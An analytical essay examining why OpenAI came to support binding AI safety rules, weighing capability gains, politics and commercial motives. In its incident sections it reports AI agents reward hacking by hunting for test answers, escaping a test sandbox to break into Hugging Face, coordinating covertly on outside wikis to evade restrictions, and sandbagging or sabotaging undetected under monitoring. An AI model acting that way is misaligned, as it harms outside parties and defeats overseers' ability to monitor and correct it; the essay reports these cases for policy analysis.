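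There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement either, and CAISI would work one out with the developers. Khan accepts that CAISI needs their expertise, but she points out that whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. She wants CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them, and make the final decision itself.

Khan's second objection is about timing. Congress can override state laws with a single vote, while CAISI may need years to build its tests. If preemption came first, California's SB 53 would stop applying to the risks it covers before anything replaced it. Khan considers this the plan's most acute danger.

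The third is capacity. A developer may release its model if CAISI misses the deadline, so a model is most likely to be released without a finished evaluation when CAISI is busiest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. She estimates that the Obernolte-Trahan draft implies funding of roughly $100 million a year. She expects CAISI to be shorter of people than of computers, because the experts it needs can earn far more at the companies it would test. She also asks why OpenAI wants a new industry of private assessors. There are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could do the assessments themselves, perhaps sooner, and the developers would not be paying their own examiners.

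Khan thinks Congress could adopt the transparency reports and whistleblower protections fairly quickly, because existing laws already contain usable versions of both.

OpenAI had answered some of this in advance by proposing to phase in CAISI's duties. It offered guiding principles in the blueprint and expected others to help work out the details. It also called the state laws a foundation for federal legislation, "not its endpoint".

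Phasing in federal duties addresses the complaint about missing tests, because each duty can wait for the test it depends on. A test that Congress wrote into a statute in 2026 would probably be out of date within a year or two. But if preemption takes effect immediately, slower phasing means a longer gap between losing state rules and gaining federal ones. Congress could avoid this by phasing in preemption too, for instance by overriding the state duty to report incidents only once the federal reporting system is running. OpenAI did not propose that, but Anthropic came closer by proposing to limit preemption to the specific functions that Congress had taken over.

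The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, was more favorable. He wrote that the blueprint exceeded his expectations "a lot" and might amount to a "Minimum Viable Deal" for people who fear that AI could kill everyone. His doubts were about what would happen to the deal in Congress and afterward:

- Fines of a million dollars, the maximum per violation under SB 53, would not deter companies this large, and even billion-dollar fines probably wouldn't on their own.
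- The federal government might not enforce the law, or might enforce it selectively.
- The state laws are already weak compromises, and Congress would probably weaken them further.
- If Congress overrode state laws on all frontier risks and then never returned to the subject, the country would have given up a great deal for modest transparency.
- Politicians might decide that they had solved the problem.

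The third doubt is the best reply to OpenAI's statement about a foundation. Even if OpenAI wants federal law to go beyond the state laws, it does not control the bargaining, and in September Lehane said the company would accept imperfect bills. Nathan Calvin of Encode also liked much of the blueprint, but Mowshowitz reports that Calvin was extremely wary of accepting preemption.

Mowshowitz worried less than Khan about the lack of blocking power. He thought the White House and security agencies would step in if a test result were alarming enough, whether or not a statute required it, and that the companies would cooperate. He also quoted the policy analyst Dean Ball, who liked the plan because testing by a civilian office, mostly without classified procedures, would be less likely to turn into a licensing regime.

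Informal pressure might well stop a model that could disable the national power grid. Such pressure seems less reliable in the hospital example, where the safeguards fail only against skilled testers and the company can say it is working on a fix. Informal pressure would also depend on the same federal officials Mowshowitz does not trust to enforce a law evenly.

### Was it a U-turn?

Euronews presented OpenAI's request of 9 September as a change of direction, though its language editions differ on how sharp the change was. The German headline calls it a "Kehrtwende" (about-face), while the French one, *OpenAI change de cap et demande des règles nationales contraignantes sur l'IA* (2026), says only that OpenAI is changing course. Euronews also noted in its summary that the request came a week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company had delayed over cybersecurity concerns. Writing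 for Reuters, Shah called the request a "major push" for binding rules.

"U-turn" is a fair description of OpenAI's shift since March 2025, because the company reversed its position on both binding duties and liability. The Next Web found the September list broadly similar to the EU's AI Act, which OpenAI had once lobbied to soften.

The date is wrong, however. OpenAI had made the main reversal by June, when it published the blueprint, three months before Astra came out. In September, Lehane added a deadline, a few further duties and a more urgent tone. A reader who saw only the Euronews headline could easily conclude that the company had changed its mind within a week of releasing a powerful model.

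The word also obscures OpenAI's position before March 2025. Altman proposed licensing in 2023, and the voluntary partnership was a departure from that. The 2026 proposals partly return to the earlier position, bringing back compulsory testing and outside audits but not the license. Altman went to Washington in June to argue against government approvals, according to ARY News' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals*.

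## Did faster AI progress and safety incidents cause the change?

Faster AI progress and safety incidents explain part of the change. AI's rapid progress in hacking is a plausible reason for OpenAI's June blueprint, and a break-in by the company's own models in July almost certainly shaped what it added in August and September. Neither explains why OpenAI asked for so little in 2025, when it already expected far more powerful models.

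### OpenAI's explanation

In the September post, Lehane cited three signs that policy had to move faster: the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, early evidence that AI was accelerating AI research, and an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He said little about why these called for a law, when a company that builds a more dangerous model could tighten its own rules instead.

The best argument for binding rules over voluntary promises is that AI can now harm people who have no dealings with its developer. A chatbot that gives bad advice mostly harms its users, who can switch to another one, but an agent that can break into computers may harm a company that has never bought anything from the agent's developer and cannot check its safeguards. The developer's promises to others give that company little protection. Lehane also expected models from around the world, including open ones, to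 approach today's frontier, and OpenAI's promises do not bind their developers.

Binding rules also matter commercially. Safeguards cost money and take time, so a careful developer falls behind a careless one unless both must follow the same rules.

### How much better did AI get at hacking?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking abilities *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls unprecedented. Bullock, who studies the national security risks of AI, describes a remarkable shift in Washington afterward. The Trump administration had dismissed such risks for months, but its officials began to speak of balancing innovation and safety, and some considered licensing frontier models much as the Food and Drug Administration licenses drugs. The White House ordered a voluntary testing program led by the National Security Agency. Representative Trahan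 wrote that Mythos had motivated her to support the draft bill with Obernolte.

In a May letter posted on Rep. Latta's website, lawmakers noted that financial regulators and allied governments had begun to examine the threat to banks and critical software providers.

OpenAI's own models were also improving. The company rates them under its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules from December 2023 that require stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. It first treated a model as "High" in hacking ability in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for Astra. It confirmed that rating on 1 September.

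Astra's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws is enough for that rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the ability to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal, is also enough. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks on both. It also got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

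Astra also behaved better than Sol when OpenAI tested whether models would attack the systems around a test instead of solving the task. Without its normal safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But Astra is harder to supervise. OpenAI found that when testers told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes get away with sabotage, which makes its good behavior in the other tests somewhat less reassuring.

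Astra is weaker evidence for mandatory rules than Lehane implied, because OpenAI's voluntary framework worked roughly as intended. The company noticed the danger, delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and limited its most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. A week before Lehane's post, Altman called the Trump administration's voluntary review of Astra a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The case for a law depends on the worry that another developer, or OpenAI next time, will be less careful.

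### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. He called for "extreme caution" and feared that nobody was prepared.

Pachocki's most specific worry was about monitoring. Modern models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehavior. He reported that OpenAI could rely on it less and less because models are getting better at controlling what they write and can solve harder problems without writing anything down. He concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

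Pachocki also thought the world would need more powerful AI to defend itself against dangerous AI. In the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) called this a circular argument that OpenAI does not entirely resolve, since the answer to powerful AI would be more powerful AI. Pachocki's two positions are in tension, but they can fit together if the slowdown applies to everyone. A company that slows down alone may lose the ability to defend against its less careful rivals, but if they all slow down, it can build defenses at a safer pace. This is one of the better arguments for binding rules, although the rules would also have to reach developers in other countries.

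On the day of Pachocki's essay, the company published OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), with figures on how its researchers use AI agents:

- By mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organization. Before June, they had worked less in total than the humans.
- The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000.
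- Researchers ran more experiments each in August than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.
- OpenAI had met its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

These figures show that OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on agents, but not how much faster research is going. Kahn wrote that agents produce more than three days of research output for each human workday, but OpenAI had measured how long the agents ran, and an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. The company's computing power had also grown, which by itself allows more experiments. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI warned that overall progress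 would probably be slower than these metrics suggest.

The figures are a good reason to require companies to measure and report their progress, but they do not show that voluntary commitments had failed. OpenAI had asked for such a requirement in June and did so again here.

The same post also has more direct evidence on whether companies can slow down by themselves. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons. Over the next week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training runs it studied, but researchers used more on other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Any rule meant to slow development would have to account for this shift to other models.

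### What happened at Hugging Face?

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during a test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to find out what they could do. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions, which they inferred Hugging Face might store.

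According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began on 12 May, when agents in training started leaving messages for one another, although they were supposed to work separately. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. By 4 July the agents had overloaded an internal service. The security team repaired it without understanding the significance of the messages, and testing resumed. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July. The company linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

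The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI later disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

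OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that it should never have happened. It paused some training for two weeks and let two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behavior. It also admitted two failures that matter for policy. These tests ran without the monitors it used on many other projects, and the people who could have acted did not understand the early warning signs. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

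This is much better evidence for binding rules than Astra is. OpenAI already had useful monitors but had not extended them to these tests, and an outside company suffered as a result. A legal duty to monitor models during testing would have addressed that gap.

Officials responded quickly. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed on the incident. On 23 July House members introduced two bipartisan bills. One would require security audits, and the other, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let federal officials order a shutdown. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said the incident was "precisely why" the country needed secure testing with government agencies. He had proposed compulsory testing by the National Security Agency before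 OpenAI disclosed the incident.

On 31 July, Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, wrote to Altman to ask for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect and stop the activity in real time. Greg Casar, another Democrat, asked OpenAI for its logs but did not get them. In a follow-up letter, his office called the company's 31 August answers "insufficient".

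### Which other incidents came up in September?

Reuters reported two more discoveries in the days around Lehane's request. On 4 September, Seetharaman and Satter (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI agents had started using a German-language wiki for programmers as a message board in May. Outside researchers counted more than 15,000 edits, in which agents shared ways to cheat on tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups.

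Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet. Four people said that some inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged the investigation and said it had disclosed relevant incidents.

On 9 September, the day of Lehane's post, Satter and Seetharaman (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that the activity had spread much further. One researcher counted 18 more sites and another group counted 23, including a wiki that a high school chemistry teacher had set up in 2008. Reuters could not confirm every site, and described the behavior as short of hacking and in some ways closer to spam. The harm was small, apart from the hours that the German site's operator spent cleaning up. It is more worrying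 that the agents found ways to post on the web when OpenAI had allowed them only to read it.

Other developers had incidents too. Shah reported that Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests, and disclosed a fourth case on 9 September. Meta reported a similar incident. The case for common rules is stronger when several developers make the same kind of mistake within months than when one company is careless.

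### Does the order of events fit?

OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June, almost six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the break-in cannot have caused the company's main reversal. The blueprint already said the world needed "more than voluntary commitments", close to the wording Lehane used in September.

There is no sign that the agents' messages influenced the blueprint, although an OpenAI team had noticed them a few days before it, in late May. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. The blueprint would also have required companies to report incidents only with deployed models, and anyone writing it with the May activity in mind is unlikely to have left out models in training.

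Mythos fits the June date much better. Anthropic announced it in April, and OpenAI put "cyber offense" first among the abilities it said raised concerns. The blueprint also cited early signs of AI speeding up AI development, and OpenAI's figures show its agents' total working time overtaking its researchers' at some point from June onward. OpenAI could reasonably have seen both trends in May.

Mythos changed the politics at the same time as the threat, so we cannot tell from the dates alone why OpenAI asked for federal rules in June. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that the blueprint came a day after a White House order on advanced AI and alongside the Obernolte-Trahan draft. OpenAI would probably have asked for the rules if Mythos had alarmed it, but it might also have done so if it was untroubled by Mythos but expected Congress to act and wanted to influence the result.

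The case that the July incident caused the change is much stronger for August and September. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. On 9 September Lehane asked for the federal notice rule, which closely matches the July incident, in which OpenAI's models got past another organization's security controls and into its protected systems during an evaluation. Lehane also wanted a duty to monitor for misalignment, and those tests had lacked monitoring. It is hard to think of another event that would have led to both requests within two months.

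However, OpenAI notified Hugging Face soon after tracing the break-in, so the notice rule would have required roughly what the company did anyway. OpenAI was slower to disclose the wiki incidents, which the rule would probably not cover. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. One outside expert called some of the agents' activity on the German site a hacking attempt, which might bring it under the rule, but OpenAI disputed that. OpenAI had, however, promised a framework for reporting misalignment incidents.

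Astra and Pachocki's essay help explain the urgency in September and the new idea of slowing down. Pachocki hoped for "shared safety bars", and three days later Lehane used the same phrase. But Pachocki also wanted "widely mandated safety bars for continued development" and suggested that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Lehane asked governments to establish such standards but didn't name an enforcer, so if the chief scientist's warning drove the company's position, the company didn't take all of it to Congress.

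### Why did earlier warnings not lead to the same demands?

Altman's warnings in 2023 led to an even stricter proposal, a federal license. It is harder to explain why OpenAI asked for voluntary rules in 2025, when its models were more capable than in 2023. Axios described this as a wider change among top AI companies, from "begging for regulation" and warning of dangers to projecting confidence about growth and beating China.

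OpenAI's leaders still expected extremely powerful AI. Pachocki recalls in his essay that in mid-2023, early results with reasoning models convinced him and a colleague that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetimes. They spent that night at the office wondering how to alert people. Later that year, OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework to plan for dangerous abilities that its models did not yet have.

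Astra was also not the first model to approach one of the framework's thresholds. In June 2025 OpenAI's models were nearing the "High" level for biological risks. The company responded with stronger safeguards, more testing and help from outside experts, but did not ask Congress for binding rules. Two months later, Lehane asked California for a way around the state's requirements. In February 2026, when OpenAI first treated a model as "High" for hacking, he still did not list any duties that a national standard should impose.

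OpenAI has barely explained why it changed its mind. Lehane's remark about a "recent jump in capabilities" concerned only some of the California bills. He did not mention the March 2025 submission or explain why a voluntary partnership had seemed sufficient then.

A fuller defense of the change is that regulation has drawbacks, which are reasonable to accept only once a danger is clear. In 2025 OpenAI's evidence of danger was forecasts and test results. By September 2026 its models had broken into another company, and it had released one that could attack well-protected systems. High is also a lower level than Critical, so OpenAI could consistently have thought that its own safeguards were enough for High but not for Critical.

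This defense best explains the move from 2025 to 2026. It does not explain why OpenAI dropped licensing between 2023 and 2025, while its models were becoming more capable. Laws also take time, which weakens the defense further. OpenAI acknowledged that CAISI alone would need time to prepare for mandatory evaluations. A company that expected dangerous models within a few years had good reason to ask for that work to begin in 2025, before it had a Critical model to release.

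## Did politics, competition or commercial interest cause the change?

Politics probably explains much of the timing of OpenAI's change, and commercial interest probably shaped the kind of law it asked for. The best direct evidence comes from Lehane, who told a reporter in May 2026 that some states were going to regulate AI in any case and that a government role would give the public confidence in the technology. OpenAI's employees also reportedly put pressure on the company. Claims that OpenAI wanted to burden its competitors, prepare for a share sale or keep up with Anthropic are inferred from the timing and from OpenAI's interests.

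### Was regulation coming anyway?

One view is that OpenAI accepted binding rules because it could no longer avoid them. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026), which drew on the May interview, described the industry's push for a friendly federal law as "foundering" and OpenAI's work in the states as a "backup strategy". The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, also calls reverse federalism a backup, adopted after the Trump administration struggled to override state laws.

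Lehane came close to agreeing. He said that California, New York and Illinois were not waiting for permission from Washington, and told Politico that the question was "what kind" of AI regulation they would adopt, never whether they would adopt any.

Lehane ran the policy, so his statement of motive deserves more weight than outsiders' guesses. But he was talking about three Democratic states, and Congress had passed nothing. He also said that similar state laws would create "the standards that we originally called for at the federal level". That account is generous to OpenAI, which in March 2025 had asked for a voluntary partnership and relief from state rules.

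In Washington, the pressure came first from the White House. According to Lawfare, Trump's December 2025 executive order opposed "onerous" state regulation of AI. But after Mythos, some of his officials began to discuss licensing frontier models. The administration then set up the National Security Agency's voluntary tests in the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

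The order came a day before OpenAI's blueprint, and OpenAI praised it as "another important step forward" when announcing the blueprint. So by June, asking for binding duties defied the White House less openly than it would have a year earlier. The talk of licensing also gave the company a reason to offer something milder. Compulsory tests that could not block a release would look like a compromise between a license and no rules. This reading fits the dates and Altman's lobbying that month against approvals, but nobody at OpenAI has confirmed it.

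On 12 June the administration went further and used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its new Fable 5 model. According to Bullock, Anthropic in practice had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Bullock called this a de facto licensing regime, imposed abruptly and without due process. A developer that has seen a competitor lose a product this way has a good commercial reason to prefer a statute with known tests and deadlines. The restriction came too late to explain the blueprint, but it may help explain why Lehane asked in July for a "consistent and repeatable approach" to testing.

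A bargain in Congress also seemed possible at the time. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported on 12 June that the White House and members of Congress were discussing a deal to override some state AI laws in exchange for support on children's online safety. They had no agreement or bill text. A coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI the same day, showing that state officials could still act while the federal talks continued.

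#### What did voters think?

Public opinion gave politicians little reason to defend the industry. An NBC News poll found that 26% of US voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*). Angelo, writing on 17 April, called the poll recent but did not give its dates or sample size. Still, sampling error in an ordinary national poll would not explain a 20-point gap.

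Most Democrats and most Republicans did not know which party had the better plan for AI, according to an Ipsos poll that City Journal cites without a date or sample size. Neither party had an established lead on the issue, so both could still gain by taking it up.

However, voters who dislike AI do not necessarily want rules on frontier models. Angelo linked the backlash to lost jobs, higher electricity bills and harm to children. The federal safety law that OpenAI wanted would address none of these. The polls therefore help explain why the company supported Adam's Law, but they are weaker evidence of why it sought the federal law.

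A broader argument about public trust connects the two. Beier and MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* that many Americans do not trust AI and that only swift action by Congress can restore that trust. A company that agreed with them might want a federal law even if voters did not know what was in it.

#### Was OpenAI preparing for a Democratic Congress?

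Two days before the November elections, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that OpenAI was about to start a policy campaign to align with a "harsher Washington". Lehane and his team had been collecting proposals for it since August. Meta was also strengthening its ties with Democrats. OpenAI's preparations overlap with the September request, but they began two months after the blueprint, so they fit the later push better than the main reversal.

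Lehane gave VandeHei and Allen a different reason. He said the company's priorities and its urgency were a response to "rapidly advancing capabilities".

Lehane's September post asked Congress to act before it adjourned, which meant passing a law before the Democrats could take over. His reason for that deadline is hard to interpret. OpenAI may have wanted to settle the matter while Republicans still controlled both chambers and a mild law was more likely. But the post did not mention preemption, the main thing the company stood to lose under Democrats, and Lehane would probably have pressed for it openly if that had been the motive.

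Expecting regulation also does not explain why OpenAI supported stricter rules than it had to. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had fought the company over SB 53, told Politico that he would have expected OpenAI to push for the Illinois bill to match the California and New York laws and leave out audits. Instead, OpenAI endorsed a bill that required them. Calvin called the company's earlier state lobbying "extremely reactive and haphazard" and thought Illinois looked more like a "deliberate reset".

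### Would binding rules protect OpenAI from competitors?

Many critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules, or influences the regulator that enforces them, to its own advantage. In the version that best fits OpenAI, a company gains from a rule that costs it money because the same rule costs its competitors more.

Suppose that audits, monitoring and incident reporting cost every AI developer $20 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of that revenue on them. One with $100 million would spend 20%, and might leave the market or never enter it. The large developer could then recover its costs by charging more, because its customers would have fewer alternatives.

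The Next Web applied this argument to the September request. It wrote that a well-resourced laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list, so a federal law would create a "compliance floor" that a large company can easily meet but a smaller one would have to build a department to satisfy. It also reported that the government's rules for reviewing frontier models were secret and that the companies that had read them were the established ones, which would give those companies a head start in complying.

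Leading laboratories were not quite doing all of this already. OpenAI had not extended its monitors to the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in in July. It had expanded its monitoring by September, so a legal duty would have cost it less than it would have cost a developer starting from nothing.

#### Who else made the charge?

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, responded to the larger laboratories in a blog post, *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* According to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, Gomez thought their calls for safety looked like a disguised anti-competitive scheme in which "market-dominant" laboratories would define the rules for everyone. Mills also quotes an analyst who told the Associated Press that the top companies were using safety to create "a wall or a moat". Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive,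 said the AI giants want "cartel-like policy", according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

Gomez may be right, but he competes with OpenAI and so has an interest of his own. He was also responding to an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei about slowing AI development, not to OpenAI's request for a statute. Private coordination would give the leading companies much more control than a law that Congress writes and a federal agency enforces.

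Gomez's other comments could even support such a law. The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) reported that he did not want a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" in charge of making AI safe. Lehane had made much the same argument for binding rules a few days earlier, writing that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and that democratic standards should replace this "fragmented system of private governance".

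But in the same post, Lehane promised to work with other frontier laboratories on voluntary standards "with or without government support". Reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were planning a standards body strengthen Gomez's complaint. Mills says the body could start by early 2027. If Congress later copied its standards into law, a few companies would have written the public rules.

#### Does an exemption for small companies answer the charge?

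OpenAI replies that the duties would fall on "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. Lehane wrote that a federal framework should not weaken competition or entrench incumbents. If Congress limited the duties to those laboratories, the developer with $100 million in revenue would pay nothing, and the simplest form of the cost argument would fail.

The exemption would not help a company that is catching up. If Congress copied the $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53, a developer that grew past it would suddenly face most of the cost of compliance, just as it became a serious competitor. Congress could phase in the duties, but OpenAI has not proposed that.

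Even so, the advantage to OpenAI would probably be small. Mills notes that the cost and scarcity of advanced chips keep most startups from building frontier models before legal costs matter. OpenAI's strongest competitors, such as Google and Anthropic, can also afford auditors.

Regulatory capture is an even weaker explanation for the change. OpenAI was already established in March 2025, when it wanted voluntary rules. The licensing scheme that Altman proposed in 2023 would have been a much stronger barrier to newcomers than audits and reports, but OpenAI no longer wants it, possibly because a licensing agency could also block OpenAI's own releases. Self-interest may therefore explain why the company prefers audits and reports to licensing, but it does not explain why the company came to want binding rules.

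### Does OpenAI want to write the rules wherever they are made?

OpenAI has worked with state legislatures, asked Congress for a national law and, in 2025, sought relief from state rules. Stan (2026) argues in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that these positions are consistent if the company cares about "who holds the pen". OpenAI would then support whichever government lets it shape the text. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that a small group of companies, executives and investors, which has given over $180 million to political groups, has a clear interest in deciding how governments regulate AI.

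There is good evidence that OpenAI helped shape the state laws it now praises. Politico reported that California and New York adopted rules that largely reflect the company's preferences after substantial input from its lobbyists. Lehane said the lobbyists had particular success with the two governors, whom he called "incredibly important" because bills end up on their desks. He thought both governors were sensitive to the risk that an overly strict law would keep their states from profiting from AI.

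Lehane also said his model was the technology industry's campaign on data privacy. While Congress failed to pass a privacy law, lobbyists persuaded many states to adopt privacy laws that were nearly identical to one another. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because people could not sue over violations. Gizmodo described AI companies' similar efforts in the states as an attempt to "work the refs".

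OpenAI's choice of which laws to support fits the same pattern. The Next Web pointed out that the company supported bills on safety frameworks and youth protection but had said nothing about the Florida attorney general's proposal for criminal sanctions. It concluded that OpenAI cared about "which state rules, not whether" states made rules. That silence is weak evidence, though, because the proposal was only days old and companies often ignore bills they dislike.

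Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, rejected the idea that any one company had engineered the governor's decisions, telling Politico that nobody had "an outsized seat at this table". OpenAI's record in California is indeed mixed. It did not get the exemption it sought from SB 53, and it later supported Adam's Law, which lets families sue over some violations, unlike the privacy laws that Lehane took as his model.

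The larger weakness of Stan's explanation is that it would fit almost any behavior. A company can want to help write the rules whether it favors weak ones or strict ones. Most large companies want to influence legislation, and that wish did not begin in 2026. It explains why OpenAI was involved in legislation in Sacramento, Albany and Washington, but not why its drafts became stricter.

### Did OpenAI need a better reputation?

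OpenAI has publicly given a version of this explanation. Lehane told Politico that government involvement "gives confidence to the public about the nature of this technology", and Politico reported that he thought relatively strong state rules could halt or reverse growing opposition to AI. In September he called safeguards part of the "infrastructure required for widespread adoption". A company that sells AI to hundreds of millions of people has an obvious interest in earning their trust, and a law may do that more cheaply than advertising.

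Lehane's tone had changed since April, when he complained that some of the talk about AI's dangers was "not necessarily responsible". In the comments Angelo reported, he described "doomers" as people with a dark view of humanity and wanted companies to explain why AI would be good for families and society. He had a serious reason for concern, since a man had just been accused of throwing a firebomb at the gate of Altman's home. By September, though, he was warning about AI in his own post. Perhaps he had concluded that reassurance did not work, or perhaps the summer's incidents had made it implausible.

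#### The lawsuits and the planned share sale

The lawsuits over deaths linked to ChatGPT gave OpenAI a reason to support protections for children. The lawsuits explain much less about its request for a federal law, because the blueprint leaves youth protection to the states. The federal law would address biological weapons and hacking, so it would not help OpenAI defend itself in the lawsuit brought by Adam Raine's family.

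OpenAI's conduct in court also does not suggest that it puts its image first. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, described its approach as "We are going to make this litigation hell for you", according to Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*. Edelson suspected that Lehane had influenced the questions OpenAI asked but had no evidence. OpenAI denied that Lehane was involved in its legal strategy in the case.

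A planned share sale could make clear federal rules more attractive to a company. Investors must judge whether it might face bans, conflicting state laws or enormous damages, and a statute can turn some of those risks into predictable costs. But the rules could also delay products and reduce revenue, so a company planning a sale would not necessarily want them. There is no reported evidence that the planned sale influenced the September request.

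*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, grades the company on its obligations. In October 2025 OpenAI reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that cleared the way for a stock-market listing and left the original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the business. The critics write that OpenAI has since fallen short on safety and that it has dissolved four safety teams over about two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident. Dissolving a team does not prove that its work stopped, but the record is awkward for a company asking Congress to take safety more seriously.

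OpenAI also faced several official inquiries, but they do not all support the same explanation:

- California's attorney general was investigating the Hugging Face incident by early September. A public commitment to stronger rules could plausibly have helped there.
- The House Oversight Committee opened an investigation into Altman, and ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees stock-market listings, to examine Altman's business dealings. A safety law would not answer questions about conflicts of interest.
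- The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, too late to have prompted the request.

#### Why did Paul Christiano join the board?

On 9 September, the day of Lehane's post, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment more like a "PR move" than "proactive governance" because it came during an uproar over the company's safety practices. Admirers of the appointment could instead see it as further evidence that the company had changed.

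The critics themselves give a reason to doubt that the uproar created the seat. The agreement with California required the Foundation to add, within a year, one director who did not also sit on the board of the business. OpenAI would therefore have needed a new director by late October even without the incident involving its agents and Hugging Face. It met the deadline about six weeks early.

The legal requirement does not explain why OpenAI chose a safety researcher or announced the choice that day. A desire for publicity or a sincere wish for expertise may have influenced both decisions, and the date does not show which. The appointment changed the balance of power very little. Christiano became one of only two members of the 11-person board, along with Zico Kolter, who do not also help to govern the business. Because the appointment was legally required, it is not strong evidence of either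 a change in OpenAI's views or a publicity stunt.

### Did OpenAI follow Anthropic?

Anthropic often took the stronger position first at the state level. It supported SB 53 while OpenAI was seeking an exemption, and it endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405 a month before OpenAI did. OpenAI may have worried that customers, employees and legislators would see Anthropic as the responsible company.

The order reversed at the federal level in 2026, when OpenAI published its blueprint eight days before Anthropic's stricter framework. Lehane asked for mandatory federal rules and compatible international standards on September 9, three days before Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, although Mills wrote that OpenAI "followed" the essay with a proposal for international technical standards on September 21. OpenAI could still have been reacting to Anthropic's earlier advocacy, or to private knowledge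 of its plans, but the public record does not show it.

Anthropic and OpenAI had reason to cooperate as well as compete. Reporters treated their warnings as a single campaign and asked what the companies had to gain, as in AP's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*. A company that fears falling behind by being careful may welcome its rival's support for rules that slow everyone down.

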